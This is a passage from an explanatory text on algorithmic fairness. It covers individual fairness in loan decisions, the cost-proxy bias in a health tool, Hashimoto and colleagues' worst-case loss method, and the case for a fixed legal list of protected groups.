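For a loan, the left side is the difference between two people's chances of approval. If d is the difference between their credit scores divided by 20, applicants with scores of 69 and 71 may differ by at most 10 percentage points in their chance of a loan. A fixed cut-off of 70 breaks this condition, because the applicant with 71 is certain to get the loan and the other has no chance. The bank could comply by letting the chance rise evenly from zero at a score of 60 to 100% at 80. The criterion therefore requires some randomness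 in decisions near the cut-off, but unlike Cangiotti and Loi's lottery, it lets the bank use the evidence.

The difficulty is choosing d. Hertweck and colleagues point out that the criterion is no fairer than its measure of similarity, and that people find it extremely hard to agree on one in practice. In *The Fairness Field Guide*, Carey and Wu (2022) describe a health tool, applied to roughly 200 million people a year in the US, that used the predicted cost of patients' care to measure how ill they were. Black patients faced more barriers to care and their care generally cost less, so a seriously ill Black patient could have the same predicted cost as a healthier white one. If d compared predicted costs, giving both patients the same low priority would count as fair.

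The criterion also permits large gaps between groups if their members are far apart under d. Dwork and colleagues show that it produces approximately equal selection rates only when the groups are similar enough under d, and they discuss separate measures for groups that are not.

### Protecting the worst-off part of the population

Hashimoto and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, were concerned with services that lose the users they serve badly. Their method needs a minimum group size but no group labels. If P is the distribution of the data, it chooses the model θ that minimises:

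max over Q with distance(Q, P) ≤ r of E_Q[loss of θ]

Each Q is the same population with some people counted more and others less, and E_Q is the average loss under those weights. Hashimoto and colleagues measure distance with the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. They set r to (1/α − 1)², which is large enough to cover any group that makes up at least a share α of the population, if α is at most half.

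In a simpler version of the idea, a designer minimises the average loss of the fraction α of people with the highest losses, where α might be 20%.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss for 80% of people | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Loss for the other 20% | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Average loss | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Average loss of the worst-off 20% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Ordinary training would choose model 1. The worst-case method chooses model 2, under which no group with at least 20% of the population has an average loss above 0.25. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that their method limits a minority's loss at each round of retraining. It also raised minority users' satisfaction in a test of autocomplete software.

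The people with the highest losses may have nothing in common. Some may have unpredictable incomes and others may have errors in their records, so the model may fit noise and become less accurate for everyone else. The method offers no guarantee to a group smaller than α, which is also a problem with weighting gaps by group size. Lowering α covers smaller groups but gives more influence to a few very unusual records.

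The method also needs a graded measure of loss. If predictions count only as right or wrong, the worst-off 20% are all people the model misjudged, whether it is wrong about 25% of people or 40%. Their error rate is 100% in both cases, so the method could not tell the two models apart.

### The case for a fixed list of groups

A fixed list of groups gives lenders a standard they can meet. Every imperfect rule is unfair to some group, so a law that covered all groups would condemn a careful lender along with one that refused Black applicants because of their race. If legislators set the list in advance, lenders also can't choose the groups that make their results look equal, or the measure of similarity that suits them.

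A short list of groups also makes gaps measurable, because it avoids the very small subgroups of an intersectional audit. If an audit covers 5,000 men and 5,000 women and about half of each get loans, chance alone will rarely move the measured gap by more than about two percentage points.

The best argument for naming groups is that comparing them can reveal discrimination that other methods miss. Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the bias in the health tool in 2019 by comparing Black and white patients. According to Carey and Wu, 17.7% of the patients the tool selected for extra care were Black, and correcting the bias would have raised the share to 46.5%. The worst-case method could have missed this, because a model can predict costs accurately for everyone and still underestimate how ill Black patients are. Comparing patients by race does not imply that race is a simple trait. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann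 want a fuller account of racial groups, and comparing these groups can still show where institutions treat their members differently.

A fixed list will still miss groups like the one that had to pay the deposit. An auditor can also search for such groups, as Němeček and colleagues did across 56 million combinations. A gap would be a reason to investigate why the rule treats those people differently, but the legal list would still determine which gaps a lender must answer for.
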